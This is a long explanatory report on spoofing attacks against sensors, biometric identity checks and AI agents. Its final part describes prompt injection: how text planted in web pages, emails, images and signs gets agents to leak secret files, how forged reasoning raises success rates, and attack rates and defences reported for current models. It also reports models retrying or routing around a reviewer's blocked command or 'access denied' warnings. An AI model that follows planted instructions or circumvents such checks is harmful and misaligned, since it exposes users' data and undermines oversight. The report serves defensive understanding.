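Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has an authentication service called OSNMA, which adds cryptographic codes to the data the satellites broadcast. A suitable receiver can use these codes to reject data that an attacker has made up. OSNMA does not prove when a signal arrived, so an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them after a short delay may still be able to shift the position the receiver calculates.

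The service also helps only receivers that use Galileo and check the codes. The basic civil GPS signal has no equivalent. According to the *European Aviation Action Plan for GNSS Interference* (2026) by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more resilient navigation, GPS is the only satellite system authorised for commercial passenger aircraft. Authentication therefore currently does little for airliners.

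### Inaudible and light-borne voice commands

Microphones can also pick up commands that people nearby can't hear. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University in China demonstrated an attack called DolphinAttack, which carries speech on ultrasound. They varied the strength of a high-pitched tone to follow a spoken command *m*(*t*), which gives the signal

*s*(*t*) = (1 + *m*(*t*)) × cos(*ωt*)

where *ω* sets a pitch too high for people to hear. A perfect microphone would record only this tone. Real microphones distort slightly, and their output includes a small amount of *s*². Squaring the signal gives

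½ + *m*(*t*) + ½*m*(*t*)² + ultrasound

Distortion inside the microphone recreates the spoken command at an ordinary pitch, so the voice assistant receives a command that was never audible in the room.

Two years later, researchers in the US and Japan showed that light can have a similar effect. They varied the brightness of a laser to match a spoken command and aimed it at a device's microphone, which responded as if it had picked up sound. Under good conditions, this worked from up to 110 metres away. Both attacks conceal the command, whereas the fake voices used against identity checks imitate a particular person.

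There appears to be no documented case of criminals using either method. Both need special equipment, and the laser also needs a clear line of sight. The best-known tests used phones and speakers from 2019 or earlier, so it isn't clear how well current devices resist these attacks. A better speech model would not necessarily help, because the false signal arises in the microphone. The possible harm depends largely on what the assistant can do without confirmation, such as unlocking a door.

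A device with several microphones may be able to defend against commands sent by laser by ignoring any command that only one microphone picks up. Sound in a room reaches all the microphones, but a narrow laser beam may reach only one.

### When cross-checks work

Comparing microphones is an example of a cross-check, which looks for disagreement between sensors that should give consistent readings. This is different from sensor fusion, which combines their readings into one estimate. Systems often do this by giving more weight to the sensors that are usually more accurate. For a LiDAR position *x*ₗ and an inertial position *x*ᵢ, with typical errors *σ*ₗ and *σ*ᵢ, the standard formula is

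*x* = (*x*ₗ/*σ*ₗ² + *x*ᵢ/*σ*ᵢ²) / (1/*σ*ₗ² + 1/*σ*ᵢ²)

If the LiDAR is usually accurate to 0.1 metres and the inertial estimate to 1 metre, the LiDAR gets about 99% of the weight in the combined estimate. An attacker who shifts the LiDAR's position estimate by 4.2 metres therefore shifts the combined estimate by almost as much, even though the inertial estimate is right.

A cross-check on the same readings would catch the attack, because a 4.2-metre gap is more than four times what ordinary errors typically produce. This may be why a separate inertial check caught D-SLAMSpoof in simulation, even though the attack fooled programs that fused inertial data.

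A cross-check works best against sudden, large errors. If GPS shows a ship moving 5 kilometres in a minute, that implies a speed of about 160 knots, while large cargo ships stay well below 30. A slow shift is harder to catch because inertial estimates drift as small errors add up. The system has to tolerate some disagreement between them and GPS, and a patient attacker may be able to stay within that tolerance.

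The sensors also need to be independent. Sato and colleagues point out that a second LiDAR may add little protection, because manufacturers usually point LiDARs at different areas to keep them from interfering with each other. Cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors differ more from LiDAR, but researchers have found ways to attack each of them too. A ship's identification transponder broadcasts the position from the ship's navigation system, so a false GPS position also misleads nearby ships and monitoring services. The RNT Foundation reports that interference with satellite navigation can disable an aircraft's collision and terrain warnings, which are meant to catch errors.

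When two sensors disagree, the system still has to choose which one to rely on. If a car brakes when either its camera or its LiDAR detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian, but only one to cause needless braking. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, hiding the pedestrian becomes the easier attack because fooling one sensor is enough. Suppose an attacker can fool each sensor half the time, independently. Fooling both then succeeds 25% of the time, while fooling a particular one succeeds 50% of the time.

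Sato and colleagues suggest that cars slow down when sensor readings become unreliable, as human drivers should in fog. Flooding attacks should be easy to detect because they leave a distinctive random pattern in the point cloud, even though the individual points look real. Slowing down reduces the harm from a hidden obstacle even if the car doesn't know which sensor is wrong, but it also lets an attacker disrupt traffic easily.

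## Fake faces and voices in identity checks

Banks that open accounts online usually ask applicants to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and some phone services recognise customers by voice. The camera or microphone often belongs to the person being checked. Unlike an attacker who has to aim a laser at a car's LiDAR from the roadside, a fraudster at home can hold anything up to the camera or replace its footage altogether.

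### Templates and thresholds

A face check first finds the face in the picture and crops it. A neural network then turns the crop into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that pictures of the same person give similar templates and pictures of different people do not. To compare a new template *a* with a stored template *b*, many systems calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

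*s* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of the template, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Identical templates score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The system accepts the person if *s* is above a threshold, such as 0.6. Voice checks, known as speaker verification, do the same with speech recordings. The stored template comes from an earlier session or, for a new bank customer, from the photo on the identity document.

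A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers, such as those with an old document photo. Operators often choose a target for the false match rate, the share of impostors the system accepts, and look for a threshold that meets it. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*, an industry news report on tests for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes setting such thresholds as a challenge in most cases. Many systems also had trouble extracting a template from the identity document, especially when the face was rotated.

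The false match rate also depends on who the impostors are. In 2025, the department tested 16 vendors' matching systems with 1,632 volunteers. The median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the genuine person, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. At that ratio, a system that accepts 1 in 10,000 other impostors would accept about 1 in 900 similar ones. A thief with several stolen documents can exploit this by using the one whose owner is most similar to them.

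### Why a match does not prove presence

A face-matching network learns to ignore lighting, background and camera quality, which lets it recognise a customer in a new selfie. These are also much of what distinguishes a face from a picture of one, so a printed photo of the customer gets a high match score too. When someone opens an account, the system even has to match their face to a print, because the photo on their identity document is one. A more accurate matcher doesn't solve the problem and may even help the attacker, since it can recognise the customer in a worse photo.

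A fake can pass without being a perfect likeness. Suppose two people's templates are unrelated and score 0 against each other. A template halfway between them is at 45 degrees to each and scores about 0.71 against both. If the threshold for a match is 0.6, an image that produced this template would match both people. Blending two photos doesn't exactly average their templates, but it can have a similar effect.

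Edited selfies have fooled a bank's identity check. Prosecutors told an Amsterdam court that a man had used doctored images of his own face to open 46 accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO (DutchNews.nl, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026). Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advert for a flat. The scheme came to light when one application combined a woman's document with a selfie of a man's face. The defendant denied knowing about the deepfakes and said that someone else had made the images by controlling his computer remotely. The court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison (van Dijke, *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan*, 2026). The 46 accounts include only successful attempts, so they don't show how often the bank's check worked.

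### Photos, masks, glasses and make-up

In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows a fake to a working sensor. The cheapest fakes are a printed photo and a picture or video on a tablet. A flexible silicone mask costs more, but it has depth and moves with the wearer's head. Some people use the same objects to avoid being recognized (evasion), for example to enter a casino that has banned them.

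Patterned glasses are an attack on the matcher itself. In 2016, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina calculated a colour pattern for spectacle frames, using much the same method that others later used for stickers on road signs. When a man wore one pair, a network identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. The researchers had full access to that network, and it only had to choose among ten people. A bank's matcher is harder to fool because the attacker can't see inside it and has to score above its threshold for a match with one particular customer.

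Make-up can also fool face recognition. In 2021, a team that included researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used software to work out where ordinary make-up would most confuse a face recogniser. With make-up applied in those places, the system identified participants in about 1% of video frames, compared with about 48% without make-up. This was evasion, which is easier than impersonation because the system doesn't have to mistake the wearer for a particular person.

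Someone wearing patterned glasses or make-up is a live person in front of the camera, so a check for screens and masks may find nothing wrong. Operators can ask people to take off their glasses, but they can't easily forbid make-up. Edited selfies need less skill than either, which may be why fraudsters seem to prefer them.

### Liveness detection and its two errors

Liveness detection, or presentation attack detection, checks whether the sample comes from a real person at the sensor. Passive systems look only at the picture or video for signs of a fake, such as the edge of a tablet or the texture of a mask. Active systems ask the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some phones have hardware that helps, such as a depth sensor or an infrared light.

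The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for these systems:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine samples that it rejects as attacks.

Suppose a detector gives each selfie a suspicion score and rejects any selfie that scores above a threshold. Scores for genuine applicants follow a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. Scores for attacks have the same spread but an average of 60. The table shows what happens to 10,000 genuine applicants and 100 attackers at three thresholds.

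| Threshold | Genuine applicants rejected | Attackers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 107 (1.1%) | 24 (24%) |
| 45 | 668 (6.7%) | 7 (6.7%) |
| 37 | 2,420 (24%) | 1 (1.1%) |

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, developers have to further separate the scores of attacks from those of genuine applicants. If attacks averaged 80 instead of 60, a threshold of 55 would reject 62 genuine applicants and accept fewer than 1 attacker in 100.

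The best threshold depends on the use. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, suggest that automatic border gates should limit false rejections, because many genuine travellers use them, while a bank should limit missed attacks. Retries also raise the risk, since at the middle threshold an attacker who tried ten different fakes would get through at least once about 50% of the time if the fakes' scores were independent.

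### Independent tests of liveness detection

Ngan, Grother and Hom at NIST tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers in 2023. They ran each algorithm on stored pictures of about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attacks of nine types. They named only the attack types that several developers could detect well. The table shows the share of impersonation attacks missed by the best and tenth-best algorithms when each rejected 1% of genuine pictures.

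| Attack | Attack pictures | Best algorithm | Tenth-best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Printed photo or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% |

The algorithms handled familiar attacks well, but some did so by relying on clues that an attacker can remove. The ordinary pictures of printed photos and screens usually showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands. Every algorithm's error rate rose when the pictures were zoomed in to hide these clues.

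The best algorithm for one type of attack was often poor at detecting another. One algorithm caught every attack that used an ordinary photo or screen but missed 42% of attacks in each of two undisclosed categories. Attackers can look for the type a product detects poorly, so an average across attack types would make such a product seem safer than it is. The perfect score for silicone masks comes from only 207 pictures, so the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.4%.

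Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the total detected every category of impersonation attack better than the best single algorithm. Analyzing video instead of still pictures helped some algorithms but not others. To catch 99% of attacks, one algorithm had to reject 19% of genuine people when it analyzed still pictures, but only 2% when it analyzed video. However, the comparison included just 79 impersonation videos.

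NIST did not test active systems or special hardware. The Department of Homeland Security has tested both active and passive systems on ordinary smartphones. In its first round, four systems stopped every attack. Against screens and printouts, the median system missed 2% of attacks and the worst missed 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Results also varied from phone to phone.

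The 2025 round covered 6 active and 12 passive systems. The best, an active one, accepted no attacks, as reported in Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. But performance still varied widely between products and was far worse than for face matching, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. A bank therefore needs to know a product's error rates for each type of attack, not just that it includes liveness detection.

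### Video injection

The best liveness detection systems can now easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera, as Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs explains in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. In video injection, a program called a virtual camera passes footage to the identity-check software as if it came from a real camera. No screen or print was held up to a camera, so the footage has no tablet edge, glare or paper texture for a detector to find.

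A recorded video would usually fail an active check, because the attacker can't know in advance which way the check will require the person to turn. With live face-swapping software, the attacker can turn their own head as required while the software draws the victim's face over theirs in each frame.

In 2026, Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly used face-swapping software in live video checks. He is accused of making 38 attempts, some of which may have failed, to impersonate 30 people at a company that issues digital certificates, which people in Spain use for legally recognised electronic signatures. He also allegedly used forged documents and a custom lighting rig that imitated the documents' security features. The software briefly glitched and showed his real face, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). Face-swapping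 software normally feeds video into a call through a virtual camera, so this was probably video injection.

An identity check has to establish where the footage came from as well as what it shows. The app can look for known virtual cameras or signs that it is running on a simulated phone, and some hardware can cryptographically sign what the camera records. These are ordinary computer security measures, and an attacker who fully controls the phone may be able to defeat the app's checks. Ngan and colleagues note that on personal devices a virtual camera is not easy to distinguish from a physical one.

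Standards for testing these defences are several years behind those for presentation attacks. CEN published a European technical specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in November 2024. The testing laboratory iBeta began checking products against it in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard based on the European specification, is due in 2027. It is likely to grade attacks by complexity, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has approved a separate project on testing and reporting deepfake detection, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting*.

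No independent body appears to have published success rates for video injection. A product's good results against masks and screens say little about it.

### Cloned voices

Attackers have three main ways to imitate a customer's voice, which *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) lists as synthetic, converted and replayed speech. Synthetic speech is generated from text, while voice conversion makes the attacker's own speech sound like the customer's. A replay is a recording of the customer. Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase makes a replay much harder but does little against the other two, which can produce any phrase.

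*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that current tools can clone a voice from only a few seconds of the victim's speech, with no special expertise. As with faces, a good clone gets a high match score because it has the qualities the matcher checks for. Voice checks therefore need a separate detector for fake speech.

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions to build detectors of fake speech. Fifty-three teams took part in the fifth edition, which used recordings of almost 2,000 people, compared with about 100 in earlier editions. The main test contained 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 fakes, made with 16 kinds of attack that the teams had not seen in training. Seven of the 16 kinds were adversarial attacks, which alter fake speech to mislead the detector, the speaker matcher or both.

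The organisers' measures included the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes a detector misses equals the percentage of genuine clips it rejects. In the liveness example above, it is 6.7%. The organisers later tested four of the five best detectors on clips from older competitions and on internet clips of celebrities and politicians, using 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake clips from each source.

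| Test recordings | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, voice-check task | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake task | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians | 6.9% to 14.7% |

The detectors did worse on fakes from 2015 than on much newer ones, so better cloning can't explain the gap. Wang, Delgado and colleagues conclude that detectors learn the quirks of particular datasets. The higher error rates are probably more realistic for a bank, because its callers use different phones and its attackers choose their own tools. At an equal error rate of 15%, the bank would reject about one in seven genuine callers and accept the same share of fakes.

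Those figures also depend on finding the right threshold, which requires recordings already labelled genuine or fake. The top-ranked detector in this part of the competition separated genuine recordings from fake ones very well, but its scores were on the wrong scale for a threshold fixed in advance. Over a wide range of such thresholds, it would have accepted every clip or rejected every clip. A simple conversion of the scores largely fixed the problem, but an operator who installed the detector without checking the scale could have had no protection.

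A complete voice check also has to reject other people speaking in their own voices. It can therefore make three kinds of error, which are rejecting the customer, accepting another person and accepting a fake. One of the leading complete systems trained only on the permitted data had an error rate of 7.49% when its thresholds were set to make all three rates equal. Teams did considerably better when the rules let them use large speech models trained on outside data.

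These results may still overstate how well the detectors work. The recordings came from people reading audiobooks in English, which sounds little like a customer talking to a bank. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) tested detection in real rooms with varying acoustics and found that replays are also difficult to detect.

Detection may also get harder if phone services widely adopt a newer type of audio compression that uses a neural network to rebuild the sound. This compression leaves traces similar to those of synthetic speech, so a detector that looks for such traces could start rejecting genuine callers. In ASVspoof 5, detectors had the most difficulty with this type of compression.

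## Instructions hidden in what AI agents read

Prompt injection is also a form of impersonation, but the attacker imitates the user's instructions instead of the user's face or voice. If the attack works, an agent that reads the planted text uses whatever access the user has granted to follow it as if the user had written it.

### One stream of text

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence includes the operator's rules, the user's request, any web pages the agent has fetched and the model's own earlier reasoning. Software separates these with role tags, such as one for text from the user and another for output from a tool like a browser. Developers train the model to follow the user's text and to use tool output only as information.

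Older kinds of software can keep commands and data further apart. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, even if it contains one. A language model receives commands and data in a single sequence of tokens. The tags are part of that sequence too, and the model has to learn in training how much weight to give them.

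Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well this works. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. To make sure the probe learned only the effect of the tags, they made five versions of each passage of ordinary web text, changing only the kind of tag around it.

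The researchers then used the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. Without any tags, the average was 83%. When the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text, the wording almost completely overrode the tag. The same passages still registered as reasoning with a probability of 85%, and as user text with a probability of only 2%.

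The same happened with tool output, the text that matters most for agents. In three of the models tested, text written like a user's message but tagged as tool output registered as user text with a probability of 79% to 88%. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. It helps attackers because anyone who writes a web page can make its text read like a user's message, even though the operator controls the tags.

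To test whether style also affects what models do, the researchers added forged reasoning to their attacks, written in the style of the target model's own. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when another model rewrote the forged reasoning in a different style with the same argument. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%), so the rewritten versions probably didn't fail because they were less persuasive.

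Role confusion also predicted which ordinary injections would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but the rewriting experiment supports a causal link. The probe needs access to a model's internal numbers, so outsiders can't use it to check the leading commercial models.

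### From a planted page to an unauthorised action

In one test, Ye and colleagues run a typical attack from start to finish. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The agent can run commands on a computer that holds a file of passwords and other secrets. It fetches the page, and its software adds the page's text to the model's sequence, tagged as tool output. The page contains a hidden passage that imitates a user's request to send the file to an outside server.

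The model then generates text that is likely to come next. If it treats the passage as a request from the user, that text may be a command to upload the file. The software around the model runs the command because it has the same form as one the user might want. Every step uses access the agent already had, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the computer or steal a password.

This simple version worked 0% to 2% of the time on all the models except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. When the page also contained forged reasoning that justified the upload, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. The researchers used no trial and error, so a patient attacker might have done better.

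Email is an even easier way in, since anyone can send a message to a known address. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's messages and files. The flaw could have let an attacker extract data without the victim clicking on anything. Security researchers reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in 2025. The harm can also be physical. Ye and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a person and turn on a boiler.

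### Commands in pictures and on signs

Attackers can plant instructions in a page's text or hide them in an image, as in Zhao and colleagues' shrinking attack. Operators can counter that attack by checking the image at the size the model receives or by showing that version to the user.

Printed signs can carry commands to robots, drones and cars whose software uses a vision-language model to interpret a scene. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack in *CHAI*. Their software searches for words that would make the model choose the wrong action, then adjusts the sign's appearance, such as its colours and position. They tested the attack on drone landing, driving and tracking objects from the air, and on a small robotic car. In its most favourable test, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

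Anyone can read a CHAI sign, unlike the stickers that hide a stop sign by exploiting patterns that mean nothing to a person. The attack depends on the model's ability to read and follow language, so a model that reads better may be easier to attack. A self-driving system that uses a model only to detect objects doesn't have this weakness, because it can't follow a written command. Drivers and pedestrians would probably ignore an odd sign, so it could stay in place for some time.

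### Planted instructions on the public web

Laboratory tests can't show how often agents encounter planted instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches by grouping and manual review. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, out of 1.2 billion web addresses.

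That is about one page in 124,000. The pages came from only 285 of nearly 25 million sites. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers raised the number of confirmed injections to 15,387. The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses instructions that are worded unusually or hidden in images.

The sites' own operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl, often in technical headers that browsers don't display. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had placed on the site, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in user comments. Overall, about 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, and many of the rest used tricks such as tiny or low-contrast text.

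Many site owners seem to want to obstruct AI systems, not steal from their users. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content and about 3,000 to expose automated visitors. The most common instruction, with 3,504 cases, was to return random numbers. About 1,500 injections were meant to manipulate someone's reputation, for instance by getting the model to treat one page as the only reliable source on a topic. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, which suggests many people copy instructions from one another.

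Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these instructions work by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. They supplied each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. Some smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when software had reduced the page to plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure.

This fits the role-confusion account, at least loosely. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows a sentence came from a header or a hidden comment, so an instruction hidden there may look more like something the user typed. If so, software that strips out the code to save space makes attacks easier.

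An agent that visits random pages is therefore unlikely to meet an injection, and even less likely to obey one. But agents don't visit pages at random, and an attacker who emails a particular victim doesn't depend on how common injections are on the web. The low compliance is also a poor guide to a determined attack, because the injections on these pages showed little sign of optimised wording.

### Success rates on current models

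AI companies publish attack rates in system cards, which are safety reports that accompany new models. The table combines results from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All the attacks were in material the model read while doing a task.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
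| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks, per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks, per query | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks, per query | 0.21% |
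| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts, with safeguards | 8.5% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, a technology news site, and the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 figures come from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed Anthropic's card. The GPT-6 Sol figure is from Cross, and the other OpenAI figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both companies released newer models in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026; OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026), so the table covers slightly older ones.

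Rows from different tests aren't comparable because the attacks and tasks may have differed. Opus 4.6's perfect score in coding therefore doesn't show that it is stronger than the later Opus 4.8, which scored lower. The type of task also matters a great deal within a single model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it operated a computer through its screen. This may be partly because a screen can show text from many sources at once, often with little to indicate who wrote it.

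TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than directly through chat. GPT-6 Sol likewise resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator's rules, but only 97.13% of indirect ones. It failed on indirect attacks about 14 times as often as GPT-6 Astra, so a user who switches to a cheaper model from the same family may lose much of the protection.

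Astra's failure rate fell 18-fold on OpenAI's own test, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but only about threefold on the benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI security. The number of attempts explains little of this difference. If OpenAI's rates applied independently to each of 15 attempts, the chance of at least one failure would still fall 14-fold, from 44% to 3%.

A likelier reason is that the test resembles the training. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attack system, and also used GPT-Red in the test. The Gray Swan figure is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, but it may still be too low. It comes from 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held months before Astra's release, so none of them had been adapted to that model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best score so far on a Gray Swan benchmark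 but fell between two earlier models on coding and computer-use tests.

### Repeated attempts

Opus 4.6's rate of 17.8% at one attempt looks very different from its 78.6% by 200, but the second figure is in fact surprisingly low. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰

The chance that all 200 attempts would fail is about 1 in 10¹⁷, and the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt. In the actual test, all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of the scenarios.

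The scenarios must therefore differ in difficulty. An invented example with 100 scenarios comes close to both figures:

| Scenarios | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes at first attempt | Expected successes within 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| 63 | 3% | 1.9 | 62.9 |
| 21 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | | 17.9 | 78.9 |

Many other mixtures would fit just as well. Attempts on the same scenario may also fail together because the attacker keeps using similar wording. If so, a new idea could succeed in a scenario that seemed safe.

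An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular task. In the example, limiting the attacker to one attempt would protect almost all of the middle group but none of the easiest. An operator has to test its own tasks to find out which group each one is in. Real attackers can also retry easily, by sending many emails or putting different wordings on many pages.

### Training and classifiers

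Developers defend agents partly by training the model to resist attacks. OpenAI uses a form of adversarial training in which GPT-Red writes malicious instructions and the model learns to ignore them and finish the user's task. Learning to finish the task is essential, because an agent could resist these attacks by ignoring everything it read, but then it would be useless to the user.

Ye and colleagues argue that a model might learn either of two things from this. It might recognise that text came from a web page and ignore any commands in it, which would also stop new attacks. Or it might memorise what attacks usually look like, such as a request for a file of passwords, and fail when the wording changes. Testing a model on a fixed list of attacks can't show which it has learned. Forged reasoning succeeded against models that resisted ordinary injections, which suggests that those models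 had mostly memorised patterns.

A second defence is to use classifiers that check what the agent reads, or what it is about to do, and block anything suspicious. They face the same base-rate problem as other detectors. At the rate of injections found in Common Crawl, if a classifier caught 95% of injections and wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages, only about 1 in 1,300 of its alarms would be correct. Matching suspicious phrases does better, but more than half of the matches in Common Crawl were harmless, often because the page was an article or tutorial about prompt injection.

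Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers can also adapt to classifiers. Safeguards on Opus 4.6 lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker could still succeed in most of the scenarios.

### Limited permissions

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the harm when the model fails. An agent that can read email but has no way to send anything can't forward private messages, even if it reads an instruction to do so. The programmer Simon Willison has argued that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft, though a hijacked agent could still do other damage, such as deleting files.

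Operators can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the internet. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, a second model can review commands that would run outside the sandbox and block those it judges unsafe. The second model also reads text, so an attacker may try to mislead both models. Agents also ask the user to approve some actions.

Limits work best when ordinary software enforces them, because a model may try to get around a limit it is only asked to respect. OpenAI gave models tasks in which the reviewer had just blocked a command. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the decision, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs, usually by retrying something similar, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. In a separate test with warnings such as "access denied", GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task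 in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These tests involved no attacker, but a hijacked agent could be just as persistent.

Narrow permissions make agents less useful. People want an agent that can read a message, look up a file and send a reply, which requires all three things Willison lists. Operators can reduce the risk by letting the agent send data only to approved addresses, or by giving it access to one folder instead of the whole computer.

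### Separating data from commands

Role tags are meant to separate data from commands, but they work only if the model follows them. A stricter design enforces this separation in software. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the untrusted material and extracts what the plan needs, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse to send private data to an address taken from an email.

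Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a meeting date from an email into a calendar. The plan is to find the email, extract the date and create the calendar entry. If the email also contains an order to forward the user's files, the model that reads it has no way to forward them, and the plan has no step for doing so. The attacker could still supply a false date, because the separation stops the email from changing which actions the agent takes but doesn't ensure that the information it uses is true.

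The design works poorly when the right action depends on what the agent reads. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's latest email requests, the email contains commands the agent is meant to follow, and no plan can be complete until the agent has read it. Many of the tasks people want agents for are like this. Operators can use a strict design for routine work and keep more flexible agents away from sensitive data.

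### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

Ye and colleagues argue that defences based on known patterns will leave developers fixing one attack after another, because the boundary the tags are supposed to create does not exist inside the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that comparable attacks on databases are. On this view, the weakness comes from how language models work and will last as long as they take commands and data in one stream.

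The measured rates have nevertheless fallen quickly. Besides the results in the table, OpenAI tested whether agents on a simulated message board would follow improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure overstates how often it would happen in normal use.

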